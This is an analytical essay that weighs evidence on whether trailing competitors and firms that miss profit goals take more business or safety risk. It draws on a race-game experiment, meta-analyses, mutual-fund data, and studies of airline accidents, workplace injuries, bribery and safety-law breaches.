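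They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was statistically significant, so players did not ignore risk altogether. (One caption in the paper gives the direction of this difference the wrong way round.)

The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, conducted after the registered predictions had failed. When the full model includes each player's first move, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe (the coefficient on being ahead was −0.296, p = 0.048). Without the first move in the model, the effect was slightly smaller and not significant (−0.238, p = 0.113).

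Even these coefficients apply only after a round in which both players chose Safe. In the model, the effect of position can vary with the previous moves, so the effect in other situations is the sum of several coefficients.

| Moves in the previous round | Effect of being a step ahead, first move included | Effect of being a step ahead, first move left out |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | −0.238 |
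| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −0.037 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +0.210 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | +0.249 |

A negative number means that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. After a player's own Unsafe move, the sign reverses, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The individual p-values don't show how precise these sums are, but the coefficient for the reversal is significant (p = 0.011 with the first move included). In the simpler models, which assume that position has the same effect in all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the effect was not significant at the 5% level.

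Some of this may be a selection effect. Players can only get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, so the players in front are disproportionately those who like choosing Unsafe. Players were not assigned to be ahead or behind, so it is hard to separate the effect of their position from the habits that put them there.

The rival's last move predicted risk-taking better than being behind did. In the full model with the first move included, a player who chose Safe in the last round and would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe has about a 65% chance if the rival just chose Unsafe. Being a whole step behind after both players chose Safe raises the chance to only about 57%. *Humans Are More Diverse (2026)*, which compares people with language models in idealised AI races, also reports that the rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of what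 people did, with 48% of the total weight across five predictors. The strongest predictor varied among the language models. It was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the rival's previous move for Claude Sonnet 5.

The evidence on the rival's move also has a weakness, because part of the apparent reaction to a rival may be a difference between reckless pairs and careful ones. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered model, which allows some pairs to choose Unsafe more often than others throughout, the coefficient on the rival's last move was less than half as large and only borderline significant (0.282, p = 0.057).

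Their own theoretical model supports the title even less. They simulated a population of players using four simple strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either Safe or Unsafe. The simulation reproduced the overall differences between the three levels of risk, although none of the strategies depends on who is ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han treat the copying strategies as stand-ins for a more complicated reaction to distance, but the simpler reading is that copying is enough to produce these differences.

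"Falling behind drives unsafe development" is therefore too strong a title for these results. The experiment shows that people in a race often choose speed over safety, and suggests that they are more likely to do so when their rival has just done the same. The evidence that being behind has its own effect is weak and conditional.

### Telling calculation from bias

It is also hard to call a trailing player's Unsafe move a gamble in this game, because only players who win or tie can suffer a setback. A player who is certain to lose earns 1.4 extra points in every round by choosing Unsafe and runs no risk. Some trailing players may have chosen Unsafe just to collect these points.

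To tell whether trailing competitors take risks out of calculation or bias, researchers need cases in which the risk lowers the competitor's own expected payoff, and the experiment contains some. Suppose a player was Safe in the first round and Unsafe in the next seven, against a rival who was Unsafe in all eight. The player has earned 14.6 points and is half a step behind. Suppose also, for simplicity, that both know the ninth round is the last and that the rival will now choose Safe. The player's expected payoffs, in points, are as follows.

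| Final move | Result | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Loses, keeps all earnings | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Unsafe | Ties, may lose everything | 31.3 | 13.4 |

At 60%, catching up doubles the player's expected payoff. At 90%, catching up lowers the expected payoff, because the player would have an 80% chance of losing everything. A player who calculates the payoffs would therefore catch up only at 60%, while one who cannot bear to lose would catch up in both cases. Fernández Domingos and Han make a similar point about their simulation, in which deliberately staying behind becomes safer than winning once the risk is high enough.

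The share of Unsafe choices was almost identical whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the better strategy differs between the two. This hints that players were not calculating very closely. Against a rival who is always Unsafe, a player who is also Unsafe from the start can expect 27.2 points at 60% but only 6.8 at 90%. Starting Safe and then copying the rival gives about 16.6 at either level, since the player always finishes half a step behind. These results cover players in general and don't show that those who were behind made worse choices than those who were ahead.

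Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, found clearer evidence of unprofitable risk-taking in tournaments where the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of participants played that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when there were fewer contestants or when they could no longer see what the winners had chosen. Presumably, people who watch winners see the risks that succeeded and forget those that failed. Competition can therefore lead people to take gambles that don't pay, whether or not they are behind.

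When companies gamble, researchers rarely know the odds or the value of the prize. A gamble that was bad for the firm may have been good for its chief executive, who would have lost the job anyway if the firm had come second. And a manager who overestimates a new product's chances will make a losing bet even if the shortfall has not made them more willing to take risks.

Researchers could learn more about why trailing firms gamble by seeing how they respond to a change in the prize than by observing any single gamble. Suppose the city in the first example also offered the runner-up a $5 million contract if its bus scored at least 60. The trailing maker would be as far behind as before, but refining its existing bus would now earn a guaranteed $5 million, while the untried motor would still earn $3 million on average. If managers in that position usually switched to the safe option, they had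 been gambling because it paid. If they kept choosing the motor, the shortfall would be the more likely reason.

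## What the pooled evidence on firms shows

Some studies support each theory, so no single study can settle whether shortfalls make firms take more risk. Meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, consistently show that firms respond more the further they fall below their aspiration level. But the average effect is tiny, and many of the responses it covers are not especially risky.

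### The size of the average response

The largest of these meta-analyses, *Unfinished business* (2023), combined 516 results from 205 studies, with about 3.4 million yearly observations of firms. Each result is a correlation, a number between −1 and +1, between a firm's performance and some response, such as research spending or a change of strategy. The average gives more weight to larger samples:

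average correlation = sum of (sample size × correlation) / sum of sample sizes

Below the aspiration level, the average correlation between performance and firms' response was −0.076, so firms responded more as performance fell. Above the aspiration level, the average correlation was not significantly different from zero.

A correlation of −0.076 accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in firms' responses (0.076 squared). If shortfalls and responses both follow bell curves, someone comparing two firms and guessing that the one with the larger shortfall will respond more strongly would be right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

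The real effect is probably somewhat larger, because researchers usually have to reconstruct aspiration levels, and random measurement error weakens correlations. If half the variation in measured shortfalls were random error, and researchers measured responses perfectly, the true correlation would be about −0.107. Shortfalls would still account for only slightly more than 1% of the variation in responses.

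Unpublished studies are unlikely to change the sign of the average. *Unfinished business* calculated that it would take more than a million unpublished studies with no effect to make the result for firms below their aspiration levels statistically insignificant. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because with 3.4 million observations even a trivial correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance. A second test, which looks for gaps where unpublished studies would be, estimated that none were missing.

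*Unfinished business* describes its averages as in line with earlier meta-analyses, including *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler, 2021), which covered 113 studies. The meta-analyses draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### How widely the results differ

An average near zero could mean that nearly all firms respond weakly, or that some respond strongly in one direction and others in the opposite one. *Self-assessment versus self-improvement motives*, a meta-analysis of 99 studies that measured social aspirations, suggests that firms differ widely. The average correlation below the aspiration level was −0.084, but the correlations in 95% of settings would lie between −0.338 and +0.171. If they follow a bell curve, about a quarter are above zero. In those settings, firms respond less as performance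 falls, as threat-rigidity theory predicts.

In *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2019) tried to explain these differences using 263 results from 156 studies. They grouped the results by type of aspiration, performance measure and response, and by the firms' age, ownership and industry. The group averages ranged from −0.106 to +0.055. The strongest accounts for about 1.1% of the variation in responses, so grouping the results did not reveal a large effect hidden by the overall average.

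Another version of this meta-analysis found that results also varied with environmental turbulence. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* presents a model that suggests one possible reason. As turbulence increases in the model, the aspiration level that produces the best long-term performance falls if managers aim for a fixed result, stays the same if they aim to beat the average, and rises if they aim for a high rank. If real managers adjust their aspirations in this way, a researcher who uses one formula for every industry will misjudge some firms' shortfalls.

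The choice of peers may also matter. *Self-assessment versus self-improvement motives* compared studies that set the social aspiration at the whole industry's average or median with studies that based it on similar firms or top performers.

| Firms used for comparison | Average correlation below aspiration | Number of results | Average correlation above aspiration | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
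| Whole industry | −0.087 | 53 | +0.014 (not significant) | 49 |
| Similar firms | −0.098 | 20 | −0.046 | 14 |
| Top performers | −0.001 (not significant) | 7 | +0.104 (p = 0.056) | 3 |

Firms that trail the top performers may not respond because most of their competitors trail them too, so being behind is no cause for alarm. They may also lack the resources to copy the leaders, or stop comparing themselves with firms so unlike their own. But seven results are too few to show that firms ignore top performers. The margin of error runs from about −0.11 to +0.10, so the true response could be as strong as the response to similar firms.

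*Unfinished business* examined whether managers' characteristics could explain the differences between studies. The average correlation below the aspiration level was −0.059 in studies that included the chief executive's tenure or career experience and −0.110 in those that did not. It was −0.166 in studies that included a measure of the chief executive's education or specialization and −0.078 in those that did not. The paper concludes that time in the job makes managers overconfident and less responsive to failure, while expertise makes them more ready to act.

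These comparisons cannot support that conclusion, because they group studies by which variables the researchers recorded, not by how experienced the firms' managers were. A study of novice chief executives and a study of veterans would fall in the same group if both recorded experience. Recording a manager's tenure also cannot change the simple correlation between shortfall and response, so the gap must come from another difference between the studies.

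The paper's analysis of firms above the aspiration level has a similar flaw. The paper separated positive correlations from negative ones and reported that the average of each group, +0.087 and −0.077, was statistically significant. Sorting correlations by sign would produce a positive average and a negative one even if the correlations were scattered around zero by chance.

### Different actions counted as one response

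The meta-analyses combine studies of research spending, acquisitions, product launches and variance in returns, which differ greatly in how much risk they involve. If a shortfall made managers spend more on research but buy fewer companies, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

Actions of the same type can differ in risk. As Kacperczyk and colleagues point out, buying a company in which the buyer already owns a large stake, or doing research on existing projects, may not be very risky. An alliance with a distant partner might reduce uncertainty by bringing in new knowledge. They sorted a selection of earlier findings by what the researchers had measured. Fifteen concerned change, nine concerned risk, and only three concerned risky change. Those three were counted as risky change mostly because the researchers had compared several decisions that carried different levels of risk.

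*Self-assessment versus self-improvement motives* separated strategic change from all other responses to check whether the mixture of outcomes affected its results. The patterns were similar, which is some reassurance. But there were too few studies to divide the other responses further, so research spending, factory building and risk-taking remained in one group.

The averages therefore support the claim that firms slightly increase some activity when they fall below their aspiration levels, but not the stronger claim that they take more risk.

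### Risk and change in mutual funds

Kacperczyk and colleagues separated risk from change in American mutual funds, which pool investors' money and buy shares with it. This was possible because a fund manager can estimate the risk of a share before buying it, and can trade constantly without making the fund riskier.

The study covered 3,225 funds from 1980 to 2006. It measured change by how much of its portfolio a fund traded, how far it concentrated or spread its holdings, and whether it altered its sales fees. It measured risk by how much a fund's returns moved in total, with the market, and independently of the market.

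Kacperczyk and colleagues compared each fund's performance with that of similar funds run by the same company and, separately, by other companies. The coefficients below are for one measure of each outcome, with both comparisons in the model. A negative coefficient means that weaker performance came before more risk or more trading.

| Comparison | Effect on total risk | Effect on trading |
|---|---|---|
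| Funds at the same company | −0.998 | −0.075 (not significant) |
| Funds at other companies | +0.034 (not significant) | −0.632 |

On the other measures, too, managers who trailed their colleagues took more risk, while those who trailed outside competitors changed more without taking more risk. When the model left out the comparison with colleagues, the coefficient for the comparison with outside competitors on total risk was −0.808 and significant. Measuring only outside competitors would therefore have attributed to them an effect that seems to come from colleagues.

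The proposed explanation is that trailing an outside competitor is the company's problem and triggers problemistic search, while trailing a colleague threatens the manager's own pay and job, so the manager reacts as prospect theory predicts. Interviews supported this. One manager said that doing better than colleagues mattered more than doing well in the market. Trailing colleagues also had a stronger effect on risk in recessions, when a manager who lost their job would struggle to find another.

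The recession result counts against the idea that a threat to survival makes people cautious, since these managers took more risk when losing their job would hurt most. It fits contest theory at least as well as prospect theory, because a manager who is likely to be fired for coming last has little to lose by taking risks with investors' money.

Fund managers were most likely to make riskier changes to their holdings, such as replacing shares in large companies with shares in small ones, when they were behind their colleagues but ahead of outside competitors. Kacperczyk and colleagues had expected these changes to be most common among managers who trailed both groups. Perhaps beating outside competitors gives managers more freedom to change their portfolios.

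The study has two important limits as evidence about shortfalls. It used a single slope for performance above and below each aspiration level, so part of the result could come from successful managers taking less risk. The result also may not apply to manufacturers, because a fund manager can change a portfolio's risk in an afternoon, while a manufacturer may need board approval and years of construction.

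The study of fund managers also shows a weakness in the meta-analyses. The simple correlations between performance relative to colleagues and the three measures of risk were all slightly positive, between +0.007 and +0.020. The negative effects appeared only after the researchers controlled for month, type of fund and other influences. A meta-analysis that recorded only the simple correlations would therefore have concluded that managers took less risk as they fell behind.

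### What poker players count as being behind

Studies can also disagree because they define "behind" and "risk" differently. Zhou, Hahn and Lehman (2022), in *Towards a Multi-Dimensional Perspective of Performance Feedback and Risk Taking*, found that some researchers compare aspirations with current performance and others with accumulated wealth. Some measure risk-taking by how readily people take a risk, and others by how much they stake.

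Suppose a poker player starts with $1,000, builds it up to $1,500 and then loses three small hands in a row. She has done badly recently but is still well ahead overall. If she then bets on more hands but puts less money on each, researchers could conclude either that her losses made her bolder or that her winnings made her more cautious, depending on whether they looked at how often she bet or how much.

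Zhou and colleagues tested the definitions in simulations and in data from real poker games. In the simulations, the choice of definition changed long-term performance and survival rates. In the poker data, it changed the apparent effect of performance on risky choices.

March and Shapira's random-walk model tracks accumulated resources, whereas most studies of firms use the return earned in a single year. A rich company that has a bad year can therefore be below its aspiration level for annual return but above it for accumulated resources.

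### Low returns and high variance without gambling

Studies that measure risk by the variance of past returns have a further problem. They can find the pattern of low returns and high variance known as Bowman's paradox even if no manager's attitude to risk changes.

Occasional disasters are enough to produce it. Suppose 100 identical companies each earn 10% in a normal year, but every year each has a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that cuts its return to −30%. After five years, their records would look roughly like this.

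| Disasters in five years | Number of companies | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 10% | 0 points |
| 1 | 33 | 2% | 16 points |
| 2 | 7 | −6% | About 20 points |

The companies with the lowest returns appear to have taken the most risk, although all 100 faced the same odds. This happens because rare disasters make the spread of returns lopsided, or skewed. If the rare events were windfalls instead, the companies with the highest returns would appear to have taken the most risk.

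In *The risk-return paradox for strategic management* (2009), Henkel devised a way to separate this spurious effect from any true relationship and applied it to company data. On average, the spurious effect explained most of the negative relationship. The rest may reflect a real connection between poor performance and risk.

Fiegenbaum and Thomas found that the relationship between risk and return changes direction at the industry median. Skewness alone doesn't explain this, but a mixture of steady and volatile businesses could. Suppose every company in an industry earns 10% in the long run, but over five years the steady ones average between 9% and 11% while the volatile ones average anything from 0% to 20%. Every company below 9% or above 11% will be volatile, so variance will be lowest in the middle and higher at both ends, even though no company has responded to success or failure. The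 change of direction at the median is therefore much weaker evidence for prospect theory than it first appears.

*Organizational risk taking* (Denrell, 2008) showed that a simple model of adaptation can produce the same U-shape if organizations merely avoid activities that have performed badly in the past. Suppose two companies replace any product that returns less than 8%. The first happens to start with a product that returns 10% and keeps it. The second starts with a product that returns 2%, replaces it with one that returns 5%, and then finds one that returns 10%.

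| Company | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 2% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 6.75% |

The second company's returns are lower on average and more variable, but both companies followed the same rule, and the second was just unlucky with its first product. Denrell's model also made new predictions that fit the data. He suggested that risk-taking may be a by-product of adaptation rather than a choice managers make because failure has changed their appetite for risk.

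This is a more serious challenge to prospect theory than to problemistic search, because a company that drops failing products and looks for better ones is behaving much as Cyert and March expected. But it may not need an aspiration level to behave this way. Keil, Posen and Workiewicz (2023), in *Aspirations, Beliefs and a New Idea*, note that the aspiration model is one of two accounts of performance feedback from the tradition that Cyert, March and Simon founded. According to the other, managers may treat results as information about which activities work and move gradually towards the better ones, without classifying performance as success or failure.

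Low returns and high variance also go together when some firms are better than others at adapting to their environment, as Andersen, Denrell and Bettis (2007) showed mathematically in *Strategic responsiveness and Bowman's risk-return paradox*. This resembles Bowman's own suggestion about good managers. *Exploring Longitudinal Risk-return Relationships* simulated firms that learned a little about a changing environment and firms that moved at random, and both produced results like those of real companies. The pattern alone therefore cannot show whether managers are taking risks, learning or moving at random.

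### Regression to the mean

Measuring performance before variance ensures that the gambles being measured did not cause the earlier loss, but it does not remove regression to the mean. An unusually bad result is often partly bad luck, so later results tend to be closer to normal even if the firm changes nothing.

Suppose a strike pushes a company's return down from 10% to −20%. Customers slowly come back after the strike, and the company earns −5%, 4%, 9% and 10% over the next four years. The standard deviation of those four returns is about 6 percentage points, compared with zero for a competitor that had no strike and earned 10% every year. The struck company's data would show a large shortfall followed by high variance, although its managers took no risks. If they had launched a product during the recovery, the launch might also have been credited with an improvement that would have happened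 anyway.

Regression to the mean can also make managers look cautious. A company that has just built a factory may report lower profits because of the start-up costs, and it is unlikely to build another the following year. Its investment would fall after a profit shortfall, as threat-rigidity theory predicts, but only because it had finished an unusually large project.

### Replies and better tests

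Some researchers have replied that the paradox is too widespread to be a mistake. *Does managerial myopia explain Bowman's Paradox?* confirmed the negative relationship between risk and return, using several measures of each, a long period and a range of statistical models. Henkel and Denrell do not deny that low returns and high variance often go together in company accounts, but they question what can be inferred from this about managers. Finding the relationship again with other measures does not answer that question.

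*On the Relationship between Accounting Risk and Return* (2015) describes the direction of that relationship as unresolved. *Mean-Variance Approaches to Risk-Return Relationships in Strategy* goes further and argues that claims based on the mean and variance of returns cannot be verified within the data that produced them, and that each result therefore applies only to the companies and period studied.

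A more promising reply is to measure risk without variance. *Risk And Return* used an ordinal measure of strategic risk, which ranks risks instead of calculating how much returns varied. It still found that better performance led to less risk later, and that greater risk was followed by better performance. If that is right, risk-taking helps struggling firms recover, whereas Wiseman and Bromiley found that it deepened their decline.

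Studies that directly observe decisions also avoid the problem of skewness. This makes Greve's work on radio stations, the study of foreign market entry in *Motivation and Ability*, and Audia and Greve's study of shipbuilders better evidence about risk-taking than any study of variance.

Denrell's argument still applies to them, however, because a station that drops an unpopular format is avoiding an activity that has performed badly. Its managers may have decided that the old format was hopeless without becoming more willing to take risks. Ratios can also mislead. If a company keeps spending $5 million on research while its sales fall from $100 million to $80 million, its research spending rises from 5% to 6.25% of sales even though its managers did not decide to spend more.

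The strongest tests give people a shortfall that their own choices did not cause and then offer them options whose risks are known. The experiments in *Motivation and Ability* did this with imaginary firms. Kacperczyk and colleagues did something similar with real firms, using 206 mergers between mutual fund companies. A merger changes which colleagues a manager is compared with, even if the manager's own fund performs as before. The researchers compared funds in the three months before and after a merger with funds at companies that had not merged, so that a recession or market-wide change would affect both groups.

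## Whether firms that miss profit goals also take more safety risk

Almost all the evidence on shortfalls concerns business risk, so it doesn't show whether firms that miss their profit goals also put people in more danger. Studies that count accidents, injuries or broken safety rules have produced conflicting results. After a crash, less profitable airlines made bigger changes to their fleets than profitable ones. American airlines had the most accidents when their profits were close to target, but British manufacturers were most likely to break safety law when their profits were far from target.

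### Safety as a second goal

Managers can have an aspiration level for safety as well as for profit. Suppose a railroad's managers regard 4 accidents per million miles as normal, and this year the railroad has 6. That is 2 worse than their aspiration level, so in theory they should search for ways to prevent accidents.

They can also get used to accidents. With a weight of 0.3 on the old level, the running-average formula moves their aspiration from 4 to 5.4 after a year with 6 accidents. If the railroad has 6 accidents again the following year, the shortfall is only 0.6, although its trains are no safer.

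Serious accidents are also so rare that they give managers little feedback on safety, whereas managers see profit figures every quarter. An airline that loses one aircraft every 20 years on average will lose none in about 95% of years, and that share will be only slightly lower if its maintenance is slowly getting worse.

Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied safety aspirations at the largest US freight railroads between 1975 and 2001. They used accident costs to estimate how much each railroad learned from experience. When a railroad's accident rate moved away from its aspiration level in either direction, it learned less from its own operations and accidents and more from those of other railroads. This fits Cyert and March's account of how search widens. But the aspiration levels were for safety, so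 the result isn't evidence of what managers do about safety after missing a profit goal.

Cyert and March thought that organizations often deal with conflicting goals by attending to them one at a time, but this doesn't settle which goal comes first. Suppose an airline has just lost an aircraft in a crash and is deciding whether to replace its others of the same model. Three rules for dividing attention give different predictions about how a bad year for profits would affect the decision.

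| Rule | Effect of low profits on replacing the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Managers deal with profit first and safety only once profits are satisfactory | Replacement becomes less likely |
| Managers respond to each shortfall separately | No effect |
| Managers give priority to the goal that matters more for survival | Replacement becomes more likely, if they think another crash could ruin the airline |

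### Airlines that had lost an aircraft

INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve's study of what airlines around the world did after a hull-loss accident, which leaves an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Replacing a suspect model is expensive because the airline has to sell its existing aircraft at a discount and buy others at a premium.

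Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, the less profitable ones increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, and the more profitable ones by 29%. Among airlines with worse-than-average records, those with low profits were 50% more likely to sell than those with high profits. Less profitable airlines were also more inclined to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was most negative.

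These results favor the survival rule, which is how Gaba and Greve explain them. They reason that a prosperous airline can survive a scandal, but another crash might put an already weak one out of business. Their explanation resembles the shifting-focus model, except that managers have two goals and a crash threatens the firm more than another year of poor profits does.

The extra sales may have another cause. A crash frightens passengers away, and an airline with little profit may then have to sell aircraft because it needs the cash or can no longer fill them. Sales would rise after an accident even if the managers never thought about safety. The finding about press coverage doesn't rule this out, since bad press would frighten passengers too. Data on what the airlines bought afterwards would help more, because an airline that was mainly short of cash would be slow to buy replacements.

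Selling an aircraft reduces the seller's risk of a crash but may not reduce the number of crashes worldwide, because another airline's passengers will fly in it unless the buyer scraps it.

In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Gaba and Greve acknowledge good evidence that an airline's safety record gets worse when its margins are low, and they do not claim that unprofitable airlines are safer. Greve's explanation is that different people make the decisions. Top managers decide whether to sell aircraft, and they know what a crash would do to the airline. Managers further down have budgets to meet, may not see how their savings affect safety, and are not responsible for the firm's survival. Greve adds that top managers may suspect these savings are making the airline less safe, and may replace aircraft partly to compensate.

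For example, a chief executive might approve $500 million for new jets in the same month that a maintenance supervisor, told to cut costs by 5%, starts giving mechanics less time for each inspection. Gaba and Greve's data would include the jet purchase but not the shorter inspections.

### Accidents near the profit target

Madsen's *Perils and profits* (2013) examined accidents at 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, when federal investigators recorded 915 accidents. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates* reports that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were very close to its target, which Madsen based on its recent performance. An accident was 7% less likely for each 10% that profits were above or below the target. If that effect compounds, an airline 30% away from its target would be about 20% less likely to have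 an accident than one exactly on target.

In Madsen's results, an airline 30% below its profit target is safer than one that has reached its target, and about as safe as one 30% above it. An airline that climbed from 30% below its target to the target itself would have about a quarter more accidents. This is a problem for the view that firms cut corners because they have fallen behind, since that view implies that an airline 30% below its target should be more dangerous than one that has reached it.

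Madsen thinks people take small risks when a goal is within reach, usually without realizing it. In The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012), he says that airlines far from their targets are under less pressure to meet them. Similarly, the weightlifters took the biggest risks when a medal was close. Fear of failure could also explain why airlines far below their targets were safer, but not why airlines far above theirs were safer too.

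The shape of the relationship may also explain why earlier studies had conflicting results. According to BYU News, some found that safety improved as profits rose and others found that it declined, and they typically fitted a straight line to the data. If accidents peak at the target, a straight line will show accidents falling as profits rise when most airlines in the sample are above their targets, and increasing when most are below.

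Madsen's result is harder to reconcile with Gaba and Greve's warning about low margins. This may be partly because a low profit isn't always a large shortfall. An airline that earns 1% every year soon has a historical aspiration of about 1%, so it is always close to its target, which is where Madsen found the most danger. An airline whose return has just dropped from 10% to 1% is far below its target. But an airline that earns a steady 10% is also close to its target, so Madsen's result cannot by itself explain why airlines with chronically low profits would be less safe than those with chronically high profits. The less profitable airlines may have less money for maintenance.

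The accidents in Madsen's data ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting an aircraft, so his result may be more about everyday carelessness than the chance of a disaster. The result held up when he repeated the analysis with 5,829 less serious incidents. The effect is tiny in absolute terms. The Daily Universe cites an estimate that a passenger could fly every day for about 35,000 years before dying in a crash. Madsen points out that a 7% higher risk would still leave over 32,000 years.

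### Injuries at firms that just meet forecasts

Madsen expected the same pattern in other industries, and a study of workplace injuries supports him. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Missing a forecast can be very costly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), they give the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% after its quarterly profit missed the forecast by a penny per share.

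The researchers used injury records from 2002 to 2011, which US employers had to report separately for each workplace. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports a sample of more than 35,000 yearly observations of workplaces belonging to 868 companies. The researchers left out regulated companies, so their evidence covers different industries than the airline studies do.

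At companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, the median workplace had 4.24 reported injuries a year per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the other companies. After controlling for other influences, Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12% in their summary, and UCLA Anderson Review gives a range of 5% to 15%.

The injuries seem to have come from heavier workloads and smaller budgets. At companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were more common when output per employee was higher and when there were unusually deep cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. A 10% rise in output per employee went with only about a 1% rise in injuries compared with other companies.

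These companies had not fallen short by the end of the quarter, though many had probably been about to. A manufacturer that expects to miss its forecast by one cent a share might make up the cent by canceling a training course and adding a Saturday shift. It would then appear in the data as having met its forecast. A manufacturer heading for a 30-cent miss cannot make up the difference this way, so its managers have less reason to try.

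Companies that missed their profit goals by a cent or two per share are harder to explain, because many of them must have tried just as hard to meet those goals. Their managers may have refused to push workers further. Caskey and Ozel's comparison cannot show this, because it groups companies by the profits they reported rather than the profits they were on course to report when managers had to decide.

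An analyst's forecast also differs from the usual aspiration level because outsiders set it. A company can beat both its own past results and its competitors and still disappoint investors. The study is therefore better evidence about pressure to reach a visible target than about falling behind rivals.

Other research suggests that a lack of money itself makes firms less safe. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found higher injury rates at companies that were short of cash or had taken on more debt. Since cutting safety costs nothing up front, this suggests that some firms that are short of money still take risks that require no spending. But it doesn't refute the idea that managers near failure become cautious, because a worker's injury rarely threatens a company's survival the way a crash can threaten an airline's.

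### Shortcuts that break the law

A shortfall may also change the kind of risk that managers take. Xu, Zhou and Du (2019), in *Deviant Versus Aspirational Risk Taking*, compared bribery with research and development, using 9,633 yearly observations of 2,224 companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2007 to 2013. They expected managers of firms below their aspiration level to want a quick solution, which research seldom provides.

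Since companies don't report bribes, Xu and colleagues estimated them from entertainment and travel expenses, where Chinese managers sometimes hide such payments. They calculated how much a company of a given size and type would normally spend and treated anything above that as suspected bribery.

Suspected bribery rose as companies fell further below their industry's average return (a coefficient of −0.73), while research spending did not change significantly. The estimates imply that when a company far below the average closed the gap by about 6 percentage points, its suspected bribery fell by about 25%. Among companies above the average, research spending rose with performance, while suspected bribery did not change significantly. Results were similar for companies that fell below an aspiration level based on their own past performance. A researcher who measured only research spending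 would have concluded that shortfalls had no effect on risk-taking at these companies.

Closing the same gap reduced suspected bribery by 45.5% in provinces with weaker legal institutions, but the relationship disappeared in provinces with stronger ones. The relationship also held in highly competitive industries but was not significant in less competitive ones.

A company that has lost sales may spend more on entertaining customers to win them back, which would look like bribery in this measure. But companies would presumably do this everywhere, so it doesn't readily explain why the effect vanished where the law was strong. Companies also seem to have regarded this expense account as sensitive. After the government began an anti-corruption campaign, one railway builder's reported entertainment and travel spending fell from 800 million yuan in 2013 to zero in 2014.

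Breaches of safety law are closer to the question than bribery, which seldom injures anyone directly. In *Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance*, Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues matched 187 privately owned British manufacturers that had broken safety or environmental law between 2008 and 2012 with 187 similar firms that had not. In their models, the further a firm's return on assets was above or below its aspiration level, the more likely the firm was to have broken the law. Madsen found the opposite among airlines.

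Their simpler figures give much less support to this conclusion.

| | Firms that broke the law | Matched firms that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Below their own past performance | 93 of 187 | 89 of 187 |
| Below their industry's average | 84 of 187 | 81 of 187 |

The simple correlation between breaking the law and performance below the firm's own past was −0.09, and for performance below the industry average it was zero. The large effects appear only in models with many controls, including a correction term that Wiengarten and colleagues calculated partly from each firm's return on assets. These effects depend so much on how the model is built that they are weak evidence against Madsen's result.

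The two studies also measure different things. Britain's safety regulator received reports of about 70,000 accidents in 2017–18, but courts convicted only 493 firms, typically after a death or after reckless or repeated violations. Deliberate neglect might lead to a conviction, but the small risks that people take without noticing, the kind Madsen had in mind, hardly ever would. There is no reason why these two kinds of risk should peak at the same level of profit.

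*Why “Good” Firms do Bad Things* (2010) found that large US manufacturers were also more likely to act illegally as they rose further above their own aspirations or outsiders' expectations. Wiengarten and colleagues suspect overconfidence is the cause. In their study, spare resources generally did not stop firms above their aspiration level from breaking the law, which suggests those firms were not acting out of desperation.

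### When a shortfall is likely to endanger people

These studies do not support a general rule that firms take more safety risk when they miss a profit goal, but comparing them suggests some conditions under which firms would. No study has tested these conditions together, so what follows is an inference from separate results, some of which conflict.

Managers seem more likely to risk safety when doing so could get them to the target, which would explain why accidents and injuries peaked close to it. UCLA Anderson Review describes a similar pattern in pollution, with US companies releasing 15% more toxic material when they were on the edge of missing their forecasts than when they were sure to miss or beat them. Suspected bribery in China, however, kept rising as the shortfall grew, perhaps because a bribe may win a contract large enough to rescue the company, whereas canceling a training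 course may add only a penny a share to earnings.

The visibility of the harm also seems to matter. A hull loss makes the news, whereas the cost of injuries is usually delayed and hard to trace, as Caskey and Ozel point out. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed, especially where internal oversight was weak or few workers belonged to unions. Analysts may protect workers by watching the company, but they also produce the forecasts that put companies under pressure, which may endanger workers.

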